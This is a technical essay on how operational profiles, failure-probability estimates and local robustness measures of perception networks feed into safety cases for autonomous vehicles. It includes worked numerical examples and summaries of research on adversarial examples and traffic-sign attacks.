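# From perception robustness to system safety claims: operational profiles in the assurance of autonomous systems

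## Why a robust network is not yet a safe system

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and underwater vehicles mostly perceive their surroundings with neural networks. These programs learn from examples how to turn camera images and other sensor data into descriptions such as "stop sign 25 metres ahead" or "pedestrian on the left". Every such network is sometimes wrong, so anyone judging whether the vehicle is safe needs to estimate how often the network will be wrong in use and explain how its errors affect the vehicle. One way to estimate the error rate is to combine measurements of how the network behaves around individual images with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs the vehicle will meet. This gives a failure probability for the network, which then serves as evidence in an argument about the safety of the whole vehicle.

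### Three claims about a stop sign

The maker of a car that must recognise stop signs through a camera might claim that the network labels 98% of the images in a test set correctly, that its answers stay the same when somebody alters those images slightly, or that the car stops where it should on the roads it drives. None of these claims implies the next, although they are easy to confuse.

Test accuracy is the fraction of a fixed set of images that a network classifies correctly. Zhao, Huang and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) that it can be used to estimate the failure rate in use only if those images statistically represent the conditions of use. Often they don't, because developers tend to collect balanced data so that the network does well on every category. A stop sign half hidden by a branch may appear once in the test set but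 every morning on a particular commute.

A stable classifier can still be unreliable, as Zhao and colleagues note with the example of one that answers "dogs" to every picture. They therefore count stability only where the answer is also correct, and call this astuteness. But a network that is astute around ten thousand test images may receive no similar images on the road.

The network belongs to the perception component, which turns sensor data into classes, objects or positions. Other components sit between perception and the brakes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a reference design in which the vehicle also predicts what other road users will do, plans a path, and runs a second channel that checks the plan and can reject it in favour of a fallback manoeuvre. These later stages can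 cancel a perception error or amplify it.

Attacks that fool a recognition network can be much less effective against a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a recognition network. The original papers had reported success rates averaging 51.6%. On four commercial car models with driver-assistance cameras, the overall success rate was 6.67%. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, but worked reliably in the other two, so the cars were not immune. One likely reason for the low rate is that once the system has detected a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until the car has passed it. To hide the sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the network at every moment when it might otherwise detect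 it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the network has five chances to detect a stop sign and misses it each time with probability 0.1, independently. The car with memory misses the sign only if all five attempts fail, which happens once in 100,000 approaches. Suppose the network also detects a stop sign that isn't there with probability 0.01 per attempt. One such error in five attempts is enough for the car to register a phantom sign, which happens in 4.9% of cases. Memory therefore makes missed signs rare but phantom signs almost five times as likely. Both effects are weaker in practice because real camera frames resemble each other and their errors tend to occur together. Measuring the network's accuracy or stability would not reveal either system-level figure.

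### Adversarial examples

The stickers build on a discovery by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they started with pictures that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They found a barely visible change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed that the change is small but deliberately chosen to be the worst possible, and that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

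How robust a network appears depends on whether the disturbances are random or the worst possible. In the 2013 experiments, one small network that read handwritten digits got only 1.64% of its test images wrong. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability pockets in the space of inputs, which random sampling around an image will rarely find.

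Local robustness is a general term for how stable a network's output is within a small region around one input, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by no more than a fixed amount at any pixel. An engineer can ask whether the region contains any adversarial examples, or what share of the region gets a wrong answer. These questions would have very different answers for the digit network above, and calculating a failure probability requires the share.

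The fragility is probably not peculiar to early networks. Goodfellow and colleagues traced it to the largely linear way in which networks respond to their inputs, because many tiny changes that each push the output in the same direction add up. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proved that in convolutional networks (the kind long standard for images) with random weights, a change of the order of ‖x‖/√d usually suffices to flip the decision, where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector and d is the number of values in it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so √d is about 388 and the change is about a quarter of one per cent of the image's length, up to a constant factor that depends on the network. The proof covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions,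 so it leaves open what training does, but it shows that the problem can arise without bad training data.

### Conditions, and how often they occur

An assessor cannot tell from any of this how often the car will meet an input that the network gets wrong, because that depends on what the car will meet.

Developers usually describe a vehicle's intended surroundings by an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they designed the vehicle for, such as kinds of road, speeds, weather and light. An ODD specifies which conditions may occur but not how often. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) describes an ODD as an operational profile without the distribution.

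The operational profile is much older than the driverless car. It comes from software reliability engineering, where John Musa, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, defined it in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) as a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. Musa wanted developers to put the most effort into the operations that would be used most. Musa's later slides (1999) illustrate the idea with a telephone system in which an answered voice call with no pager involved has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered 0.17, a fax call 0.15, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. A telephone system has few enough operations to list, but the profile of a camera-based perception component is a probability density over an enormous space of possible images, which an assessor can only estimate from data.

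Two places can share an ODD but have different operational profiles. Suppose two towns both fall within an ODD of urban streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, day or night, dry or wet. In the first town, 2% of the images that reach the network show rain at night; in the second, 20% do. If the network misclassifies one image in 1,000 in rain at night and one in 100,000 otherwise, it will make about 30 errors on a million images from the first town and about 208 on a million from the second. The network, the ODD and the error rate in each condition are the same in both towns, but the overall failure rate differs by a factor of about seven. These numbers are invented, but Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, use heavy rain as an example of how a single failure probability for all conditions can mask a weakness in some of them.

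### The probability of misclassification per input

The calculation for the two towns is a coarse version of a general definition. Zhao, Huang and colleagues defined the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi, as

pmi = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x runs over all possible inputs, I(x) equals 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 if it does not, and Op(x) is the density that the operational profile assigns to x. In words: add up the probability of every input that the network gets wrong. If one drew inputs independently from the profile for ever, pmi would be the fraction of errors in the long run.

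The integral weights each misclassification by how likely its input is under the operational profile. A cluster of adversarial examples that almost never occurs in operation therefore adds almost nothing to pmi, however alarming it looks in a demonstration, while an ordinary error that occurs often adds a lot. But someone who sticks a printed pattern on a sign chooses the input rather than drawing it from the profile. A pmi computed for ordinary traffic covers accidental effects of weather, light and dirt, but it doesn't cover sabotage unless the profile includes deliberate attacks.

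Safety engineers have long used the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for systems that act only when called upon, such as a reactor's shutdown system. It is the chance that the system fails the next time it is needed. The pmi applies the same idea to classifiers by treating each input as a demand. The fit is imperfect because demands on a shutdown system are rare and well separated, whereas a camera delivers many frames a second, each much like the last. Salako and Muhammad, whose own measure is the probability of failure per classification, count each call of the classifier as one demand, not each camera sample, and concede that independence between successive calls is at best an approximation.

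The pmi measures how often the classifier makes an error, not how often the vehicle crashes. At ten classifications a second, a pmi of one in 100,000 means an error every 2 hours and 47 minutes of driving on average. A vehicle with that error rate is tolerable only if most of the errors are harmless, and the kind of error matters as much as the number. Salako and Muhammad use an illustrative log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, which either lets a planned manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. The monitor intervenes needlessly twice and lets two dangerous plans through. The overall failure rate of 8 in 100,000 does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

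Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also apply the integral at a higher level. They replace the image with a whole traffic scenario and the misclassification with a vehicle failure, such as a crash or a near miss, to obtain a probability of failure per scenario. This probability is closer to what the public cares about, but it is much harder to estimate from the network alone because it also depends on the rest of the vehicle and other road users.

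### From a number to an argument

Research on operational profiles and research on fragile networks were largely separate for years. Reliability engineers knew how to test software on inputs drawn from a profile, but their methods did not account for adversarial examples or the huge input space of images. Robustness researchers measured robustness in regions around images and often took a plain average when they wanted a figure for the whole network. A 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues combined the two approaches by dividing the input space into small cells, measuring the network's astuteness in each, and weighting the results by the profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to larger images and connected it to the safety of whole systems, with trials on a simulated underwater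 vehicle and a physical ground vehicle.

Testers measure regions mainly because this needs fewer labelled images than drawing images from the profile and counting the errors. A good network rarely makes errors, so counting them takes a great many images, each of which needs a true label. If a cell is small enough that everything in it shares one true label, a tester can generate thousands of variants of a single labelled image and check them all without further labelling. The saving depends on whether the cell does share one label, and on how well the variants resemble what a camera records.

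The resulting probability is useful only as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument breaks a claim about the whole system into smaller claims until each rests on something one can inspect, such as a test result, an analysis or a design record. British nuclear regulation has long required safety cases. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless vehicles, which is also built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft set no single performance threshold that every vehicle must pass, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains, so manufacturers must argue why their evidence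 is enough. Much of that evidence will not be statistical. Herd and colleagues observe that industrial safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest, and that complete statistics for an entire system are typically neither available nor required.

In the scheme of Dong and colleagues, work also flows back down from the system to the network. Analysis of the vehicle's hazards determines which misclassifications count as dangerous and how large a pmi is tolerable. Knowledge of the operating environment guides the choice of data, and the statistical model tells the assessor how many local measurements it takes to bring the uncertainty down far enough. Seen from the bottom up, the chain has seven links:

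1. Data: the assessor collects inputs that approximate the conditions of use.
2. Profile: from these data the assessor estimates how probable different inputs are.
3. Local measurement: around individual inputs, tests show how often the network departs from the true label.
4. Aggregation: the assessor weights the local results by the profile and adds them up into a pmi.
5. Confidence: a statistical model turns the estimate into a bound, such as a value that pmi exceeds with no more than 5% probability.
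6. System consequence: a model of the vehicle relates misclassifications to hazardous events.
7. Argument: the safety case sets out the claim, the evidence and the assumptions, so that a reviewer can challenge each of them.

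## Estimating the operational profile from data

Suppose a classifier fails on 0.1% of inputs on clear days and 2% on rainy nights, and meets no other conditions. If rainy nights make up 5% of its use, the pmi is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. If they make up 30%, it is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%. An error in the profile therefore becomes an error in the pmi. Even at a 5% share, rainy nights cause just over half of all failures, so an assessor who assumes 5% when the true share is 10% will understate the pmi by about a third.

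The same arithmetic corrects a test set whose mix of conditions differs from the mix in use. Suppose the developers test 1,000 clear-day images and 1,000 rainy-night images, and the classifier gets 1 and 20 of them wrong. The raw error rate is 21 in 2,000, or 1.05%, more than five times the pmi for a place where rainy nights are 5% of use. The assessor multiplies each result by the condition's share in use divided by its share in the test set. The weights are 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for clear days and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for rainy nights. The 21 errors then count as 1.9 + 2.0 = 3.9, and 3.9 in 2,000 is 0.195%. This corrected estimate is sensitive to chance, because a single clear-day error accounts for almost half of it. If chance had produced no clear-day errors, the estimate would have been 0.10%, and with two it would have been 0.29%.

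### Why datasets rarely match use

In their method, Dong and colleagues assume that the available dataset is a sample from the operational profile, but they concede that this may not hold. Developers balance their data partly because they don't yet know the profile when they train the network, and testers collect difficult cases on purpose. Zhao and colleagues point out that driving a car for many miles samples scenarios at random from the profile, whereas scenario-based testing picks the situations most likely to cause trouble.

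*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a public dataset as only a proxy unless someone has established how it relates to the intended use. It cites an evaluation in which the language model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another, so changing only the assumed mix of the two tasks substantially changed the model's inferred reliability. Deployment records are better but still incomplete, because they may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and users give feedback selectively.

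Dong and colleagues list several ways to build a more faithful "operational dataset": weighting existing data, adding images from generative models or simulators, scaling up records from similar earlier products, and asking experts. They note that this dataset needs no manual labels, because a profile describes only which inputs occur. A manufacturer could therefore record camera images from ordinary cars for a year and use them to weight a much smaller labelled test set.

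All of these remedies still require finding out how often each condition occurs in use. Weighting cannot compensate for a condition that is missing from the test set, such as snow, because there are no results to weight. A generative model trained on a skewed dataset will tend to reproduce the skew unless an engineer sets the proportions, and a simulator produces whatever amount of fog its operator specifies. The frequencies have to come from weather archives, traffic surveys, fleet records or expert judgement. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) describes how an analyst can turn a statement such as "most driving happens on highways during the day" into probabilities that add up to one, or into ranges when experts won't commit to a number. A dataset that is a random sample from use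 needs no weights, because it already reflects the profile, and weighting it would count common conditions twice.

### Kernel density estimation

With two named conditions, a profile is just two percentages. The general definition of pmi requires a probability density over all possible inputs, and a standard way to estimate one is kernel density estimation (KDE). It places a small smooth bump on every recorded input and adds the bumps up. In one dimension the estimate at a point x is

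Ôp(x) = (1 / nh) · Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

where X₁ to Xₙ are the recorded inputs, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve), and h, the bandwidth, sets its width.

Where data are thin, the choice of bandwidth h can make a gap between recorded images look like an ordinary part of the profile or an impossible one. In a simple example, each image is described only by its brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three recorded images have values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With a bell-curve kernel, the estimated density at 0.75, in the gap between 0.6 and 0.9, is 0.92 for h = 0.1, 1.31 for h = 0.2 and practically zero for h = 0.02.

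Analysts commonly choose the bandwidth h by cross-validation, fitting the density to part of the data and keeping the h that makes the remaining data most probable. Dong and colleagues did this for a practice problem set by Siemens Mobility, whose inputs are points in a unit square, and obtained h = 0.2. They divided the square into 250 × 250 cells and estimated each cell's probability as the density at its centre times its area, 0.000016. The bandwidth is fifty times the side of a cell, so neighbouring cells receive nearly the same probability and the estimate loses any fine structure in the true profile.

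To find out how far the estimate might be off, they use the bootstrap. The analyst draws n points at random from the n recorded ones, allowing repeats, computes the density again, and does this B times. The spread of the B results at a point x gives the variance

σ̂²(x) = (1 / (B − 1)) · Σ_b (Ôp_b(x) − μ̂(x))²

where μ̂(x) is their average. Theory gives roughly the same quantity as Op(x) · ∫K²(u)du / (nh). Taking the square root and dividing by Op(x) shows that the relative error grows as the density shrinks. With 10,000 data points, a bell-curve kernel and h = 0.1, the standard error is 1.7% of the estimate where the density is 1, and 53% where the density is 0.001.

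The bootstrap cannot detect errors caused by conditions missing from the data, because it only resamples what was recorded. In a region with no data nearby, all B estimates are close to zero, so their variance is also close to zero, and a condition that the developers forgot to record looks like one that certainly never occurs.

### From pixels to a compressed space

KDE works for points on a square but fails for raw images, which have too many dimensions. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's brightness range in two gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a number with 237 digits, while the collection holds 70,000 images. Almost every cell is therefore empty, and almost every possible image is far from all the recorded ones.

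Dong and colleagues therefore compress the images first, reasoning that an image's label depends on its features rather than its individual pixels. They use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. An encoder reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. They use 8 numbers for the digits, 16 for small colour photographs, and 8 for the camera images of a simulated underwater vehicle, each of which has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. They then run KDE in this compressed space, called the latent space, and assign each resulting density to the decoded image. Their cell-based model uses these densities as weights. Eight dimensions are still a lot, because a box one tenth of the range wide on every axis fills only a hundred-millionth of the space.

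Some evidence suggests that density estimates work better after compression. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested the hypothesis that density estimates are poor at flagging unfamiliar images only when they are computed from pixels. Densities estimated by a generative model trained on another network's internal representations matched the best existing detectors. But detection only requires ranking inputs by familiarity, whereas an operational profile requires their actual frequencies.

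The same work emphasises that the choice of space can fundamentally change the shape of the distribution. For example, if a quantity x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we describe it by z = x² instead, half of the data fall in the lowest quarter of the range. Low values then look more common than high ones, although the underlying data have not changed. An encoder also stretches some regions and squeezes others. The probability of a whole region stays the same under such a change if one calculates it properly, but the density at a point in the latent space is not the probability of a fixed-size region around the corresponding image.

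Compression also discards information. Dong and colleagues report that their reconstructed underwater images kept the essential features of the objects and blurred the "less important background". The background can matter to a profile, because murky water, glare and drifting particles are largely background and can make a network fail. If the encoder gives a clear image and a hazy one the same code, the profile gives them the same weight, even if the network handles only the clear one. Rare features are especially likely to be lost, because training minimises the average reconstruction error, to which they contribute little.

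Low density may not indicate where the network fails, so an assessor may not be able to rely on it to skip much of the testing. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) examined a version of this question using simulated and measured radar images, and found that detecting unusual inputs in the latent space could not replace measuring the classifier's accuracy.

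### Rare conditions

The improbable tails of a profile are the hardest parts to estimate, and they can account for most of the pmi. Suppose one input in 10,000 shows dense fog, and the network fails on 20% of those inputs but on only one in 100,000 of the others. The pmi is then about 3 in 100,000, and fog causes two thirds of it. A random sample of 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing no fog. An assessor with such a sample would estimate the pmi at 1 in 100,000, a third of the true value, and bootstrapping the sample would not reveal the error.

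Real recordings are less informative than this random sample. A camera recording ten images a second collects 10,000 in under 17 minutes, all in much the same weather. An estimate of how often fog occurs therefore depends far more on the number of separate days and places recorded than on the number of images.

### Counting conditions

Because a density over images is hard to estimate, many assessors define the profile over named conditions and count how often each occurs. The result is coarser, but a reviewer can compare it with outside statistics. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns teams of language-model agents, estimates a profile in this way from a log of past use. It applies the imprecise Dirichlet model, which requires the assessor to choose the total weight s of the prior but not a single prior belief about the frequencies. If a log of M entries contains m of a certain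 kind, the model puts the expected share of that kind between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). For a condition that never appears in 1,000 entries, with s = 2, the range is 0 to 0.2%. Unlike an estimate of zero, this range allows for the condition occurring in use, but the true share can still be higher. A condition that makes up 0.3% of use has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 independent entries.

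The quality of the count depends on the list of conditions. Aviation engineers have given this problem particular attention. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an operational design domain (ODD) by its parameters, their ranges and, where relevant, how often different values occur. The parameters include weather, flight conditions and the health of the system itself, such as whether a sensor has failed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines the failure probability of a trained model by the same weighted sum as pmi and calls a careful description of the input distribution a key requirement when defining an aviation ODD.

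Kaakai and colleagues illustrate their scheme with a component for use during take-off, specified for speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the component is used on them, its range in use extends to Mach 0.5. There are too few data on take-offs from below sea level to train a network, so the network covers only altitudes from 0 feet up. The range in use, the specified range and the range the network has learned therefore differ, and the failure probability depends on how often flights are inside one range but outside another.

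Some of their data categories describe errors that are hard to notice. "Inlier" data look normal but result from a mistake in data handling, such as a mix-up of units. "Novelty" data lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description included a missing parameter. For example, a car maker whose ODD lists rain and light but not dirt on the lens would count images taken through a dirty lens as ordinary. Counting more images would not reveal the mistake, because lens dirt is not one of the parameters being recorded.

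Recorded data can also help define the boundary of an ODD. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) places a kernel on each recorded operating condition and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if the combined kernel value there is high enough. The method resembles KDE, but it merges duplicate records first and keeps the number of visits only as background information, so a condition that an aircraft met a thousand times shapes the region no more than one it met once. The method therefore yields an ODD and cannot replace an operational profile.

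### Exposure from fleets and public statistics

Vehicles already in service provide the most direct evidence of the conditions vehicles encounter. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines two public sources to price insurance. Crash reports to the US road safety regulator don't include miles driven, so the paper takes mileage from figures published by the driverless taxi operator Waymo, which cover 170.7 million miles without a human driver across four metropolitan areas up to December 2025. The paper leaves out crashes in several other cities because no reliable mileage was available for them, and describes local conditions in 5,239 map cells across seven cities.

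These data are good enough to compare crash rates between cities, but a mileage total doesn't show how many of the miles were driven on rainy nights. A fleet's records also reflect its operator's decisions. If the taxis stay in the depot during storms, the logs will contain little driving in storms, and a profile based on those logs will be wrong for a service that runs in all weather.

Profiles change with time as well as place. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) treat winter and summer in the same city as two different distributions over scenarios. In their illustrative numbers, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the winter distribution and 9% of the summer one. If the car failed only in adverse scenarios, and at the same rate in both seasons, its failure probability would be more than a third lower in summer without any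 change to the car. How far an assessor may reuse evidence from one season in the next is a separate question about statistical confidence.

Public statistics usually describe one factor at a time, and combining them takes care. Suppose weather records show rain during 10% of driving time and traffic counts show that 30% of driving time is at night. If the two were independent, rainy nights would make up 3% of use. But the actual share could be anywhere from 0%, if it only rains by day, to 10%, if it only rains at night. The classifier at the start of this section has a failure rate of 2% on rainy nights and 0.1% in all other conditions, so its pmi could be anywhere between 0.10% and 0.29%.

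### Measuring representativeness

Once an assessor has a profile, the natural check on a test set is to ask how far its mix of conditions departs from it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, measure this with the total variation distance

D = ½ · Σₖ |πₖ − θₖ|

where πₖ is the share of condition k in the set of test scenarios and θₖ its share in use. The distance is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have nothing in common. It also limits the damage a mismatch can do, because switching from one mix to the other changes the failure probability by at most D times the difference between the highest and lowest failure rates of any condition. In the opening example, moving rainy nights from 5% to 30% gives D = 0.25, and 0.25 × (2% − 0.1%) = 0.475 percentage points, which is exactly the difference between the two pmi values.

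Since nobody knows the true shares θₖ, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate them by combining observed counts with a prior belief. The prior consists of expected shares yₖ and a strength n₀, which acts like a number of imaginary scenarios seen in advance. After n real observations, of which cₖ fall under condition k, the estimate is

θₖ = (n₀yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n)

They let n₀ vary between 5 and 20 and report the resulting range of distances instead of a single value.

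Their numerical example uses five factors with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which makes 32 combinations. The factors depend on each other in plausible ways. For example, adverse weather is more common on urban roads. They generated 1,600 test scenarios and deliberately oversampled hard conditions, multiplying the weight of adverse weather by 1.4, urban roads by 1.3 and night by 1.25, with smaller multipliers for heavy traffic and low speed. They report distances of 0.0011 to 0.0045 between these scenarios and the estimated profile, and conclude that the scenarios are highly representative.

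These distances are implausibly small. Even 1,600 scenarios drawn at random from the assumed baseline would typically be about 0.05 from it by chance alone. Calculated directly from the published probabilities and multipliers, the oversampled scenarios are about 0.11 from the baseline, more than twenty times the largest value reported. The reported distances grow almost exactly in proportion to n₀/(n₀ + 1,600), as one would expect if the test scenarios had also served as the observations of real use. In that case the calculation compares the test set mostly with itself. The authors warn in general terms that the test set and the profile often come from the same limited data and can share its biases.

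The method is sound as long as the observations of use are independent of the test set, but even a small distance can matter. If the network fails 2% of the time in its worst condition and almost never elsewhere, a distance of 0.0045 allows up to 90 extra errors per million inputs, which may exceed the whole error budget.

### When the tests came from a different profile

An assessor may also accept that the profile is uncertain and ask how bad the consequences of that uncertainty could be. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) answer this question for systems that have passed all their tests. They consider nuclear protection software, such as the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B power station, which went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claimed failure probability of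 one in 1,000.

If N independent tests drawn from the profile produce no failure, the standard upper bound on the failure probability is about ln(1/α)/N, where 1 − α is the desired confidence. With 3,000 tests and 95% confidence the bound is 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo extend this to tests that fall into several classes of demand, with nᵢ tests in class i and a share pᵢ of that class in use. They consider every combination of class failure probabilities qᵢ that would still have had a chance of at least α of passing all the tests, and look for the one with the highest overall failure probability, Σ pᵢqᵢ. A slightly pessimistic approximation turns the condition into Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α), which works like a budget. Raising qᵢ costs nᵢ per unit and adds pᵢ to the overall failure probability. The worst case spends the entire budget on the class with the most use per test, which gives

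q ≤ maxᵢ (pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

In one example, 3,000 failure-free tests cover five classes, and the rarest class has only 6 tests because it is expected to account for 0.2% of use. If that class actually makes up 10.2% of use, and the most common class correspondingly less, the formula raises the bound on the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.051. An exact calculation gives 0.040, because six passes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability in that class is at most 39%, and 10.2% of 39% is 4%. An older formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.002 for the same case, about a twentieth of the exact figure.

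Adding 300 tests to the rare class, a tenth of the original total, reduces the worst case to 0.0022. Adding 300 to each of the five classes guarantees the original bound of 0.001 as long as no class's share exceeds its expected value by more than ten percentage points. Testers who can't estimate the frequency of a rare condition precisely can therefore compensate by testing it more than its expected share would justify, provided they record the class of each result.

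This bound applies only if the system passes every test, which perception networks seldom do. A classifier that fails on 2% of rainy-night inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 150 such tests in a row. Bishop and Povyakalo can also assume independent tests because a protection system resets after each demand, but there is no such reset between successive video frames. Finally, the bound allows for changes in how often each class occurs, but not for changes in conditions within a class. If all the rainy-night tests took place on well-lit streets and the car later drives on unlit ones, the assessor can have the right share of rainy nights and still get a bound that is far too low. Splitting the class by street lighting would expose the problem, because the unlit class would have no tests.

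## Measuring robustness around a single input

Testers look for the network's errors, which an operational profile does not describe, by examining how the network behaves in a small region around one labelled image at a time. The region usually contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε, the radius. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.03 lets each pixel become lighter or darker by up to 3% of the full range.

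### Four measures of one region

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes four questions that a tester can ask about such a region. Their answers have different consequences for the probability of error, even if the network labels the original image correctly.

| Measure | Question | Probability of error in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no proof | Does the region contain any adversarial example? | Zero if the answer is no, unknown if it is yes |
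| Smallest perturbation | How far away is the nearest wrong answer? | Zero within that distance, unknown beyond it |
| Worst-case loss | How wrong can the network be at a single point? | Zero if the loss stays below about 0.69, otherwise unknown |
| Probability of error | How likely is a wrong answer for an input drawn from the region? | The measure itself |

A proof must show that the network gives every image in the region the same label as the original input x. In the notation of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), this means that argmax f(x₀) = argmax f(x) for all x₀ with ‖x₀ − x‖ ≤ ε, where argmax f(x) is the label to which the network f gives the highest score. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, point out that this problem is NP-hard, so computing time is unlikely to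 stay manageable as networks grow. A proof also applies only to one set of trained weights, so a developer who retrains the network needs a new proof.

Testers commonly look for the smallest perturbation with an adversarial attack, a search that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. A successful attack shows that an error exists at a certain distance from the input, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out.

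The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. If the loss stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, throughout the region, the true label has more than half of the probability at every point, so the network predicts it. A maximum above ln 2 shows only how badly the network does at its worst point.

Averaging any of the three worst-case measures over many images doesn't produce a failure rate. Suppose two networks are tested on the same 1,000 equally likely regions. Network A has adversarial examples in every region, but they fill only a billionth of each. Network B has none in 900 regions but is wrong on a fifth of each of the other 100. A scores 0% and B scores 90% on the share of regions free of adversarial examples. But if inputs are spread evenly within the regions, A fails on one input in a billion and B on one in 50. The average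 smallest perturbation and the average worst-case loss can mislead in the same way, because each depends on a single point per region.

The share of regions without a proof is still an upper bound on the failure rate if each region is weighted by its probability in use. For network A this bound is 100%, so it is uninformative.

### Probabilistic robustness and astuteness

Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of error directly. In the form that later work uses, the probabilistic robustness of a network f around an image x with label y is

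R(x, ε) = Pr[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from ω(· | x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is a random change to the image and ω is the distribution of such changes, which the tester has to specify. The probability of error in the region is 1 − R. If ω matches the way the operational profile spreads inputs within the region, this is the region's own pmi, and an assessor can later weight it and add it to the others.

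R depends on what y stands for. Webb and colleagues and Zhao's guide both take y to be the network's label for the original image, and compare the label for a perturbed image with it. By that standard, the classifier that labels every picture "dog" has a robustness of 100%. If y is the true label instead, R measures astuteness, and the same classifier averages 10% over ten equally common kinds of animal.

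*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) defines astuteness more strictly, counting an image only if the network gives the true label everywhere in its region. Dong and colleagues turned this into a probability, so a region with a few errors scores slightly lower instead of failing outright.

### Estimating the probability of rare errors

The simplest way to estimate the probability of error p is to draw n random perturbations, run the network on each and count the wrong answers. This is simple Monte Carlo sampling. Its relative standard error is about 1/√(np) for small p. If p is one in a million, the tester needs 100 million runs of the network for each region to get an estimate accurate to about 10%, and an assessment may cover thousands of regions.

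Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It uses a score s(x), the network's highest output for any wrong label minus its output for the right one. The score is negative when the network is right and zero or more when it is wrong. The method runs as follows:

1. Draw N perturbed images from ω and compute their scores.
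2. Set a level at the score that the top tenth of them reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are N images again.
4. Apply M small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes the image out of the region or its score below the level. (If ω is not uniform, the rule for accepting a change also takes account of how probable the new image is.) The copies spread out and become a fresh sample of the images above the level.
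5. Set a new, higher level in the same way, and continue until the level reaches zero. Multiply the shares of images that reached each level.

Suppose N is 1,000 and the levels are −6.2, −3.9, −2.1 and −0.8. After the fourth round of copying and moving, 240 images have a score of at least zero. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.000024, or 24 in a million. With M = 100, this takes 401,000 runs of the network. Simple sampling with as many runs would find about ten errors, so splitting gains little here. But if errors were 100,000 times rarer, splitting would need five more levels and 901,000 runs in total, and simple sampling with that many runs would almost certainly find no errors.

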